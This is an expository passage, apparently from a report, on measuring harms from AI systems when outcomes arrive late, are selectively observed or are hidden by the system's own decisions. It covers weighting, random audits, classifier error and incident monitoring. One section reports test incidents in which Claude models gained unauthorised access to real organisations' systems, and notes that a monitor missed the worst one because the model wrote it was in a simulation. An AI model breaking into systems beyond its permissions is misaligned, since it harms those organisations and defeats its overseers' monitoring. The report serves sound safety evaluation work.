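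Delay can also depend on the outcome. Prati and de Faria fill in each missing label with an estimated probability, which they calibrate on the labels that have already arrived. If one kind of outcome is confirmed sooner, those labels contain too many of that kind, and the correction works only partly. Harmful advice that puts someone in hospital will probably be reported sooner than advice that slowly drains their savings, so a predictor trained on early reports would learn mostly from the first kind.

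A developer can still use these methods to predict reports rather than harms. Chapelle's model can estimate how many reports each type of case will eventually produce, and the developer can divide that number by a value of π from an audit of cases of that type to estimate the number of harms. This estimate depends on the quality of the audit, but it properly accounts for the timing of the reports.

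### Where late-label methods fit

The methods transfer best to AI decisions whose outcomes someone routinely records. Card fraud is a good example, since customers have a financial reason to report charges they didn't make. Solozobov (2026) writes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that most labels arrive after days or weeks, and that payment companies commonly evaluate fraud models using observation windows of 120 days or more. Fraud is also common enough to provide many positive cases. Some customers never check their statements, so a bank should still audit a sample of the transactions that nobody has disputed.

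Credit default fits even better in one respect, because the lender's own systems record every missed payment. A lender that defines default as missing payments within the first year knows the outcome of every loan by the end of that year. It doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted, but that is a separate problem caused by the lending decision itself.

A hospital that uses AI to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days also has a fixed deadline. Its labels are complete after 30 days if its records include admissions to other hospitals. Otherwise, patients who were readmitted elsewhere will be labeled as not readmitted, and waiting longer won't correct their labels.

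Machine-learning methods for late labels only partly work for appeals against content moderation. When an AI system removes a post and the user appeals, the platform records the appeal and its result, and a two-stage model like Luo and colleagues' could predict both. But many users whose posts were wrongly removed won't appeal. The model would therefore predict how many appeals succeed, and the platform should not present that number as its error rate.

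Good records don't help if they arrive too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a monitor that responds when a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, falls by more than 5%. With instant labels, the monitor responded soon after performance declined. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never responded before the simulation ended.

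For harms outside these areas, a developer may be able to create a routine record. The hospital with the scan-reading software could check every patient against a cancer registry two years after the scan, whether or not anyone had complained. A patient's absence from the registry would then be much better evidence of a correct reading than the absence of a complaint. Until then, the hospital could use Chapelle's model to estimate how many missed tumours had yet to appear in the registry.

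## What if the system's own decisions hide the outcome?

A cancer registry can reveal a tumour that the software missed because doctors usually find the tumour eventually. In other cases, the system's decision affects whether anyone observes the outcome. If an AI system refuses a loan, the lender can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. If a hospital's triage tool sends a patient home, the patient may never have the test that would have revealed a heart attack. Waiting helps when labels are late, but these outcomes may never be recorded.

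*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines selective labels, which are outcomes seen only for cases that received a particular decision. Its main example is bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can miss a court date. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) faces the same problem in comparing judges with an algorithm. The algorithm might recommend releasing someone whom the judge jailed, and no record shows what that person would have done if released.

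Lenders sometimes try to predict the missing outcomes. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit-scoring model for small Malaysian businesses, trained on approved applicants. Its developers used the model to score 264 refused applicants, and it rated none of them low-risk. The paper takes this as a sign that the refusals reflected real risk and that the model will work for new kinds of applicants, but nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) describes a more careful method, in which a separate, simpler model labels only the refused applicants it is most confident about. The lender then adds more presumed defaulters than presumed payers to its training data, to bring the default rate closer to that of all applicants. These labels are still guesses, so a monitor can't use them to count wrong refusals.

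### When patients disappear for a reason

Missing outcomes cause few problems if the reasons they are missing are unrelated to what the outcomes were. Otherwise the missingness is called informative censoring, and the usual methods for incomplete follow-up fail.

Suppose a triage tool sends 100 patients home, and the hospital telephones them every week. It finds no illness in the first week, and then 40 patients stop answering. In the second week it finds 3 ill patients among the other 60. The standard survival estimate, Kaplan–Meier, divides the new illnesses in each period by the number of patients still under observation. It gives a two-week risk of 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, which assumes that the 40 silent patients were as healthy as the 60 who answered. The hospital's records would be the same whether 20 of the 40 were in another hospital with an illness the tool had missed, making the true risk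 23%, or all 40 had recovered and lost interest, making it 3%.

Chatbot logs have this problem when people who receive harmful advice stop using the chatbot. The remaining users have long, trouble-free histories, so a survival estimate based on them will be too optimistic.

### How bad could the missing outcomes be?

Now suppose the triage tool sends 8,000 patients home. The hospital follows up 2,000 of them and finds 10 who were ill. The share of patients with a missed illness depends on what the analyst assumes about the other 6,000:

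| Assumption about the other 6,000 | Ill among them | Total missed | Share of all 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None were ill | 0 | 10 | 0.125% |
| They were ill as often as the 2,000 | 30 | 40 | 0.5% |
| All were ill | 6,000 | 6,010 | 75% |

An analyst who counts only the known cases reports 0.125%, which treats the 6,000 unknown patients as healthy. Dividing 10 by 2,000 gives 0.5%, which is right only if the hospital chose whom to follow up roughly at random. Whatever the reasons for the missing follow-ups, the true share must lie between the worst-case bounds of 0.125% and about 75%, which is the share if all 6,000 unknown patients were cases.

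It is implausible that the tool missed an illness in three-quarters of its patients. As with unreported harms, the analyst can narrow the range with an assumption. For example, doctors may be able to defend the claim that the other 6,000 patients were at most five times as likely to be ill as the 2,000. In that case, at most 150 of the 6,000 were ill, and the upper bound falls from 75% to 2%.

### Weighting the patients who were followed up

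If the hospital knows why it followed up some patients more than others, it can correct for the difference. The method is inverse-probability weighting, in which each observed patient also stands in for similar patients whom nobody observed. Suppose the hospital preferred to follow up older patients:

1. Record whatever affected the choice, here the patient's age. Of the 8,000 patients, 2,000 were over 65 and 6,000 were younger.
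2. Work out each group's chance of a follow-up. The hospital followed up 1,000 patients in each group, so the chance was 1 in 2 for older patients and 1 in 6 for younger ones.
3. Give each followed-up patient a weight of 1 divided by that chance. Each older patient counts as 2 and each younger patient as 6.
4. Add up the weights of the ill patients. If 8 of the 10 were older and 2 were younger, the total is 8 × 2 + 2 × 6 = 28, or 0.35% of the 8,000.

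The weighted figure is lower than 0.5% because the hospital had followed up too many older patients, who were ill more often.

The method works only if the hospital recorded every reason for follow-up that is also related to illness, and every kind of patient had some chance of a follow-up. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both conditions to get a single estimate of how an algorithm performs.

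Every kind of patient must have some chance of follow-up, and this condition fails if, say, the hospital never follows up patients without a telephone. No weight can make other patients represent them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the condition is rarely reasonable to assume for selective labels, because experts treat the cases that seem obvious to them in the same way every time. If doctors never test patients who look perfectly well, the data can't show how often those doctors are wrong. Very small chances are also a problem, because if the hospital follows up 1 in 500 patients of some kind, a single ill patient adds 500 to the estimate.

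The condition about recorded reasons is riskier to rely on because the hospital can't check it from its own records. A doctor sees how a patient looks and moves, but may never write it down. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that computer scientists' methods for selective labels usually assume this condition holds.

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found a case in which unrecorded reasons may have reversed a model's predictions. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs) from an emergency department and predict which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. The training data came from 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. Another 65,854 visits led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

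Among catheterised patients, the models had an AUC of 0.740 to 0.770, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Schubert and colleagues compared the predictions for untested patients with deaths and serious heart problems over the next 30 days. The AUC was 0.381 to 0.478, so patients the models ranked as safer tended to do worse.

The proposed explanation is that doctors order an invasive test for a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal-looking ECGs therefore often have a disease that doesn't show on an ECG, and a model trained on them learns to associate such ECGs with high risk. A model trained on another hospital's cases of unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, did worst. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those it ranked in the safest tenth had a serious heart problem or died within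 30 days, compared with 5.7% of those in the riskiest tenth. A model trained on heart attacks from a blocked artery, which show more clearly on an ECG, still had an AUC of 0.709.

Those 30-day outcomes are an imperfect measure of missed disease, since some events had other causes and some patients with missed disease had no event. But the same reversal appeared in a simulation where Schubert and colleagues knew the truth. Weighting by the ECG alone did not prevent it. The method that worked was weighting by each patient's true chance of being tested, which also reflects the doctors' extra information, but a real hospital doesn't know that chance.

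### Checking a few patients at random

The hospital can choose patients for follow-up at random, so that it knows each patient's chance of being checked. Suppose it draws 400 names from the 6,000 patients without a follow-up, traces all of them and finds that 6 were ill. That is 1.5%, which implies about 90 ill patients among the 6,000. With the 10 it already knew about, the tool missed about 100 ill patients, or 1.25% of the 8,000.

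The random check's result is far above the weighted estimate of 0.35%, so age was not the only factor that mattered. Perhaps the sickest patients were too ill to attend a follow-up appointment. Correcting for age had moved the estimate from 0.5% to 0.35%, further from the random check's result.

A check of 400 patients can be more accurate than a record of 2,000 because a larger sample reduces only random error. If the 2,000 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of missed illness would be 0.24% to 0.92%, which excludes 1.25%. If the hospital followed up another 2,000 patients in the same way, it would probably get a narrower interval around the same wrong number. The random draw of 400 meets both conditions for weighting by design, since each of the 6,000 patients had a 1 in 15 chance of selection.

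The random check also has a wide margin of error. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, and finding two fewer ill patients would have lowered the estimate from 100 missed illnesses to 70. The interval is still far narrower than the 75-percentage-point range from the worst-case bounds.

The hospital also has to trace nearly everyone it selects. If it can't reach 40 of the 400, all 40 might be ill, and the upper bound on the estimate rises from 1.25% to 8.75%, before any allowance for chance. Spending more to find those 40 people would probably help more than adding names to the sample. Like any small audit, this check would probably miss very rare harms.

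### What a random check costs

In a random check, the hospital mostly makes telephone calls and runs some extra tests. This will worry a few healthy patients, but it also finds ill people who need treatment.

A lender has a harder choice. A refused applicant has no outcome to look up, so the lender would have to approve some applicants whom its model expects to default. Suppose it lends $1,000 each to 200 randomly chosen refused applicants, and 40 of them repay nothing. The lender loses $40,000, and 40 people have debts they can't pay. It could choose only from applicants just below the cut-off, which would lose less money and leave fewer people in debt, but it would then learn nothing about applicants further below. In bail decisions, releasing defendants at random could endanger other people, and a court would be very unlikely to agree to it.

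*The Selective Labels Problem* offers an alternative called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100, and a strict judge releases 80. An analyst starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes the court knows, and removes the 10 the algorithm ranks as riskiest. If fewer of the remaining 80 miss their court dates than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. The analyst doesn't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done, because the comparison uses only defendants who were released. But the method can't evaluate the release of defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed.

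A hospital could use differences between its staff in a similar way. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 patients to each of two nurses. The relaxed nurse follows up 200 and finds 5 ill, while the cautious nurse follows up 600 and finds 9. The extra 400 follow-ups found 4 more ill patients, which suggests that about 1% of the patients whom only the cautious nurse would follow up were ill.

This calculation assumes that the cautious nurse would have followed up everyone the relaxed nurse did, an assumption called monotonicity. If one nurse watches for chest pain and the other for breathlessness, they will choose different people, and the 1% won't describe any real group. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows how a weaker version of this assumption can fail when judges differ in how they interpret evidence as well as in how strict they are. The outcomes of the 400 patients whom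 neither nurse would follow up also remain unknown, so the hospital would still need to check some of them at random.

### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

Staff can also hide an outcome by acting on a correct warning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

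Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published model based on patients' health records. When the model gave an alert for an untreated patient, the simulated staff sometimes treated the patient, which sometimes prevented the harm. When nearly every such alert led to treatment and nearly every treatment worked, the model's measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model had not changed. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might switch off a tool that was preventing harm.

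Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many harms the extra treatment prevented and adding them back:

share of alerts that were right = share of alerted patients harmed + (harms prevented ÷ alerts)

Suppose a model gives alerts for 100 patients, and 20 of them deteriorate. The alerts seem to be right 20% of the time. But they also led staff to treat 50 of these patients who would otherwise have gone untreated, and the treatment prevented deterioration in 40% of those 50, or 20 patients. Counting those 20 as well, the alerts were right 40% of the time.

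In a simulation with a million patients and 100 clinicians, the uncorrected share of correct alerts was about 65% too low after the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points. The corrected figures stayed close to the truth. However, the simulated clinicians gave no weight to information that only they could see, so the simulation left out the problem most likely to spoil the correction in a real hospital. If doctors' hidden reasons for treatment led the hospital to think the treatment had saved 60% of the extra patients instead of 40%, it would conclude that half the alerts were correct.

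Accuracy can also stay high because a model does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that used to give radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce side effects, it now treats only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic has stopped treating the people who would have benefited, and they die early, as the model predicted.

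In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with treatment and 20% without. When the clinic starts using the model and stops treating fast-growing tumours, the survival gap between the groups widens from 30 to 50 percentage points, and the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The model looks better because more of the patients it predicted would die have died.

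van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that whether a rise in AUC means benefit or harm depends on who received treatment before and who receives it now. Their proof covers a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. They also show that if the predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after release, the model has changed nothing and was no use for deciding on treatment.

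A hospital can avoid much of this by withholding the model's output for some patients at random and measuring the model's accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues object that once staff rely on a tool, patients without its warnings may be at greater risk. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) replies, in effect, that the alternatives raise ethical problems too, since a hospital also puts patients at risk if it never updates its model or updates it on distorted data. The paper concludes that withholding is acceptable in some settings but not others, and may be the only workable method where nobody has recorded what staff did in response to the scores.

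Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or teams to use a model or not. These trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they end. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes setting aside a fixed number of cases at regular intervals to test whether a model's predictions are changing outcomes. This approach would suit a system that changes often.

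The case for withholding is strongest when a hospital first introduces a tool, because nobody yet knows whether it helps and staff don't yet depend on it. Later, the hospital can at least record which alerts staff acted on and what they did. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that if staff follow most of a model's recommendations and its accuracy then seems to fall, the model may be working well.

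## Can harm be measured without waiting for reports?

A developer that keeps usage logs can measure how often its system behaves badly without waiting for complaints. It can take a random sample of conversations, use software to find the suspicious ones, have people read those, and ask some of the users what happened next. The first three steps can take days instead of months. But they only measure what the system did, and the logs often don't show whether that hurt anyone.

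### Sampling conversations

A random sample has to be very large to catch rare harms. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing a harmful one. Developers therefore use classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories, to search far more conversations than people could read.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways they would regret. A small language model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe".

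The larger model flagged a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues call this "potential" because a conversation that could mislead someone may not have done so. They also looked for signs of actual effects, such as a user who expressed regret or had acted on a false belief. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or misguided actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who acts on bad advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

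The 95% interval for the 0.048%, 0.045% to 0.052%, covers sampling error but not mistakes by the models. The small model kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating, so it discarded more than a tenth of them. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's rating, which is a loose test for such rare cases. If the larger model wrongly rated 0.05% of conversations "severe", those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

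### Correcting for classifier error

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 90 harmful conversations and 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 flags, about 8%, are correct. A developer that counted every flag as a harm would estimate a harm rate about 11 times the true one.

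OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting rare harmful conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold for flagging a conversation, but the classifier will then miss more harmful conversations.

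If the developer knows both error rates, it can correct the measured rate. Let p be the share of conversations that are harmful and q the share that the classifier flags. The flags come from harmful conversations that the classifier catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

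In the example, q is 0.00109, so p = 0.00009 ÷ 0.899, or about 1 in 10,000, which is correct.

This correction is very sensitive to errors in the measured specificity when harm is rare, because nearly all the flags are then false alarms. Suppose the developer measured specificity on 10,000 conversations it knew to be harmless, and the classifier flagged 10 of them. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is then 0.048% to 0.184%. At the low end, the formula gives about 680 harmful conversations instead of 100, and at the high end it gives a negative number.

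Having people read the flagged conversations is usually better. Once readers have confirmed 90 of the 1,090, the developer can divide 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 to get 100, without needing the specificity.

Readers make mistakes too. OpenAI asked psychiatrists, psychologists and other doctors to judge chatbot responses in conversations about mental health, and the experts agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. If every response has a right answer and each expert errs independently at the same rate, 74% agreement means that each is wrong about 15% of the time. At that error rate, readers of the 1,090 flags would confirm about 226 harms instead of 90, most of them harmless conversations. Most false alarms are probably easier to judge than OpenAI's cases, but the developer should still have a second person check the flags that the first reader confirms.

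### Finding what the classifier missed

The developer also needs to know how many harmful conversations the classifier missed, in order to calculate its sensitivity. If readers check 3,000 random unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones, the rule of three implies that up to about 1 in 1,000 unflagged conversations could be harmful. That allows for about 1,000 missed cases, so the total could be between 90 and about 1,090, and the classifier might be catching as little as 8% of harmful conversations.

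In the example, the classifier actually missed 10 conversations, and a sample of 3,000 had a 3% chance of including any of them. To bring the upper bound down to 100 missed cases, readers would have to check 30,000 conversations without finding one. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

Readers could instead concentrate on conversations that the classifier almost flagged. If they check 3,000 of the 20,000 nearest to the threshold and find no harm, at most about 20 harmful conversations remain in that group. But this check doesn't cover the other 979,000 unflagged conversations, which would include those with any kind of harm that the classifier doesn't recognise.

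Testing the classifier on conversations already known to be harmful takes less work. If it flags 90 of 100, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 82% to 95%, and the estimated total is between 95 and 109. This range is valid only if the test cases resemble the harmful conversations in the log. Known cases often come from complaints or earlier flags, so they are likely to be the obvious ones. OpenAI found that when content got past the filters that should have blocked it, the classifier had usually underestimated its severity.

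Despite these problems, searching logs can reveal harms far sooner than waiting for reports. In the running example, the assistant causes about 50 harms in its first million cases. If each harm were visible in the log, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would flag about 45 of them by week 20, when only 1.8 reports are expected.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Public reports and company measurements differ enormously for chatbots and self-harm. In Mengesha and colleagues' case study, the AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and only six of the 12 were about individual people. The OECD's monitor had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

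In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week* (2025) gave ChatGPT's audience as 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. It would be easy to compare that with 12 entries in a year and conclude that the database misses nearly all the harm, but the two numbers count different things:

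| Figure | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 12 entries for 2025 | Matching news stories and other public accounts in the AI Incident Database | Harms that nobody publicised |
| 0.15% of weekly users | People with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a conversation | How ChatGPT responded, or whether it affected them |
| 0.05% of messages | Messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | How many people wrote them |
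| 9% of responses by the updated GPT-5 | Responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards in deliberately difficult test conversations | How often this happens in ordinary use |
| 4 million conversations in 2025 | Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of failures by all chatbots with US users | How many of these failures hurt someone |

Signs of crisis in a conversation don't show that the chatbot caused harm, because someone may already have been suicidal when they opened ChatGPT, and a good response might help them. OpenAI points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so a chatbot with more users will have more of these conversations even if it never makes anyone worse. To count harms, an analyst would have to know which conversations went badly and what would have happened to those people otherwise.

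OpenAI estimated that its safeguards and updated model had reduced the rate of inadequate ChatGPT responses about self-harm by 65%. But it didn't give the rate before or after the change, so readers can't calculate the number of inadequate responses. Multiplying 1.2 million people by the 9% failure rate from the tests wouldn't give that number, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the tests and warned that the error rates don't represent average use. Inadequate responses also don't always cause harm.

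Mengesha and colleagues made this kind of calculation because nothing better was available. They estimated that US chatbot users grew from 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and applied the 0.15% to every month. They assumed that 60% of responses were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. On these assumptions, weekly failures fell slightly, from about 31,000 in January 2024 to 29,000 in December 2025, while the number of users grew sevenfold. That would be a major improvement, but the estimate assumes that test results apply to ordinary conversations.

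Transcripts of the worst cases don't establish whether the chatbot caused the harm. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* describes the lawsuit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents have the transcripts and blame the chatbot. OpenAI denies responsibility and says he had shown risk factors long before he used it. A classifier that reads only the conversations can't resolve this dispute, though a court may be able to with evidence about the rest of his life.

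Newer company figures haven't replaced the 0.15% estimate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users but gave no new estimate of how many showed signs of crisis. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These are test scores, so they don't show how many users received a bad response.

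Test scores also depend heavily on the test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer simulated conversations, a failure rate ten times as high. Anthropic also runs a classifier on real conversations to decide when to show details of crisis services. The classifier flags fictional stories about suicide too, so counting its flags would overstate the number of people at risk.

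Outsiders can sometimes test a company's detection. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, created more than a dozen accounts to test the teen version of ChatGPT, which is supposed to alert parents to conversations about suicide or self-harm. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the alerts often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. A small test like this can reveal a serious gap, but it can't precisely measure how often cases are missed.

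### Anthropic's search of its old tests

Logs can also hold evidence of serious incidents for months before anyone looks for it. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing its records of cybersecurity tests, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day staff had found three incidents, involving six of the runs, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

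The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations before publishing its findings, and neither had noticed anything. An analyst who relied on reports would have counted no incidents, even though Anthropic had the records all along. A company can therefore have no known incidents simply because it hasn't looked. The tests used models without their usual safeguards, so six runs in 141,006 is not an estimate of harm to customers.

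The first search also missed an incident. To save time, Anthropic had used an agentic search, carried out by an AI system, which missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which was the oldest of the four. Reading the original 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed this incident, because it wasn't in them.

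Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The wider search is much better evidence than the first one, but it doesn't prove that there were only four incidents. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The people who designed the wider search also knew about the four incidents, so it was more likely to find those than any they didn't know about. They designed it to find incidents involving internet access, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of harm.

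A transcript can also mislead the AI reviewing it. Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that they would have missed the one it considered most concerning, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to classify the harm as not real. A monitor's average sensitivity can therefore be a poor guide to whether it will catch the worst cases. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

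### Near misses and complaints

A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, perhaps because the user noticed it in time. Near misses are useful because they are more common than harms and often visible immediately, for example when a user tells the assistant that its answer is wrong.

Suppose the assistant in the running example makes 102.5 serious errors a week. Users catch 100 of them (near misses), and the other 2.5 cause harm. If the number of errors doubled, near misses would rise from 100 to 200 a week, and the developer could see the increase within a week. Harm reports would rise only from one every four weeks to one every two, and many would arrive months late.

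Near misses track harm only if users keep catching the same share of errors. Suppose an update reduces errors to 60 a week but makes them more convincing, so that users catch only 90% of them. Near misses fall from 100 to 54 a week, while harms rise from 2.5 to 6. The developer might conclude from the near misses that the assistant had become safer, even though harms had more than doubled.

Near misses must also have the same causes as the harms. A user can easily catch a misspelt drug name but may not notice a wrong dose, so a fall in spelling errors isn't evidence that dose errors have fallen. The developer must also record near misses consistently. If it adds a button for reporting wrong answers, the count will rise even if the assistant hasn't changed. To check whether near misses are a useful signal, the developer could investigate a random sample of cases before and after each major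 update and see whether harms and near misses changed together.

Complaints are a good signal when users can recognise the harm quickly, as with a cancelled booking, but not when a harmful conversation feels good at the time. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, judgments or actions. A developer that searched its worst-rated conversations for these risks would tend to miss them. Some users expressed regret after sending messages that Claude had written for them, but by then they had already rated the conversation or moved on.

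Trends in feedback can mislead too. Sharma and colleagues found that these risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had given feedback. They couldn't tell whether the chatbot had changed or different people had started to give feedback. Repeated random samples of all conversations would avoid this problem if the classifier stayed the same.

Users and third parties also tell Anthropic about safety concerns that its automated systems didn't detect. Complaints are worth collecting even if a company searches all its logs, because a worried relative may know something that never appeared in the conversation.

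### Following up with users

A log ends when the user stops typing, so it doesn't show whether they went on to take a medicine, send a message or leave their partner, or how other people were affected. To learn about these outcomes, the developer has to ask users or link its logs to other data, such as hospital records. Stein and colleagues suggest combining usage data with surveys of affected people and with incident reports.

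The developer should follow up some users whose conversations looked harmless as well as those who were flagged, because otherwise it will never learn about harms that the classifier misses. It also needs a fair comparison, because flagged users could do worse than others without the chatbot being responsible. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm more often among vulnerable users, who may have been more likely to come to harm anyway.

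Random assignment can separate the two explanations. Suppose a developer gives a new safeguard to a random half of 20,000 users. When asked a month later, 50 people in the half without the safeguard say they regret acting on the chatbot's advice, compared with 30 in the half with it. The safeguard probably prevented about 20 such cases. The comparison doesn't show how many of the remaining 30 were the chatbot's fault. If many people didn't reply, the result could also be wrong, as with any incomplete follow-up.

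### Privacy limits

People tell chatbots things they would not want a company's staff to read, so Sharma and colleagues used a tool that summarises groups of similar conversations, which let them study patterns without reading individual chats. The privacy rules also limited them to single conversations, so a risk that builds up over months of separate chats could look mild in each one. Their filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so their rates do not cover people who use a chatbot to harm others.

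Privacy also makes follow-up harder. If a developer writes to a user about their conversation on suicide, the user learns the company has examined it and may stop confiding in the chatbot or anyone else. Asking all users for consent in advance avoids the surprise, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Stein and colleagues list data donation by consenting users and anonymised analysis among the ways to study use directly.

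Some kinds of use are missing from these studies. In a pilot study of conversations from April and May 2026, Anthropic let outside partners study patterns in its usage data. This was more access than outsiders usually get, though Anthropic reviewed every result for quality, privacy and safety before sharing the data. The pilot excluded Team and Enterprise customers, as well as API customers, who build Claude into their own products. A harm rate measured on consumer chats may therefore not apply to a hospital or a bank that uses the same model. With models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, the developer may have no logs to sample.

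## When should a monitor raise an alarm on few and late reports?

Logs don't show everything that happens to users, so a developer still has to decide how many incident reports are too many. Suppose the assistant in the running example has been in use long enough for its reports to settle at their long-run average of 0.25 a week. Every week, the developer counts the reports from the last 8 weeks, expecting 2 on average, and raises an alarm if there are 6 or more. If nothing has changed, any given 8-week window has a 1.7% chance of triggering the alarm.

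### Why weekly checks multiply false alarms

The 1.7% chance of a false alarm applies to one check, and the developer makes 52 a year. The chance of at least one false alarm is about one in four over a year and more than 40% over two years. It would be 58% over a year if the checks were independent, but neighbouring windows share seven of their eight weeks, so false alarms come in clusters.

Checking only once every 8 weeks would cut the yearly figure to about 10%, but a dangerous update might then go unexamined for two months. Silva and Kulldorff compared testing schedules for drugs and vaccines and concluded that monitors should test whenever new data arrive. That requires a sequential test, whose threshold accounts for repeated checks.

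### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running score that rises with each report and falls with each quiet week. It can use the weekly score from Wald's sequential test, which *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* sets out for counts of adverse events. The score compares how well two explanations fit the week's reports: that the rate is still at its baseline μ, and that it has risen to r times the baseline. For x reports, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

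x × ln(r) − (r − 1) × μ

With a baseline of 0.25 reports a week, a developer who wants to catch a quadrupling would proceed as follows:

1. Start the score at zero.
2. Each week, add 1.39 (ln 4) for every report and subtract 0.75.
3. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Sound the alarm when the score reaches a threshold chosen in advance.

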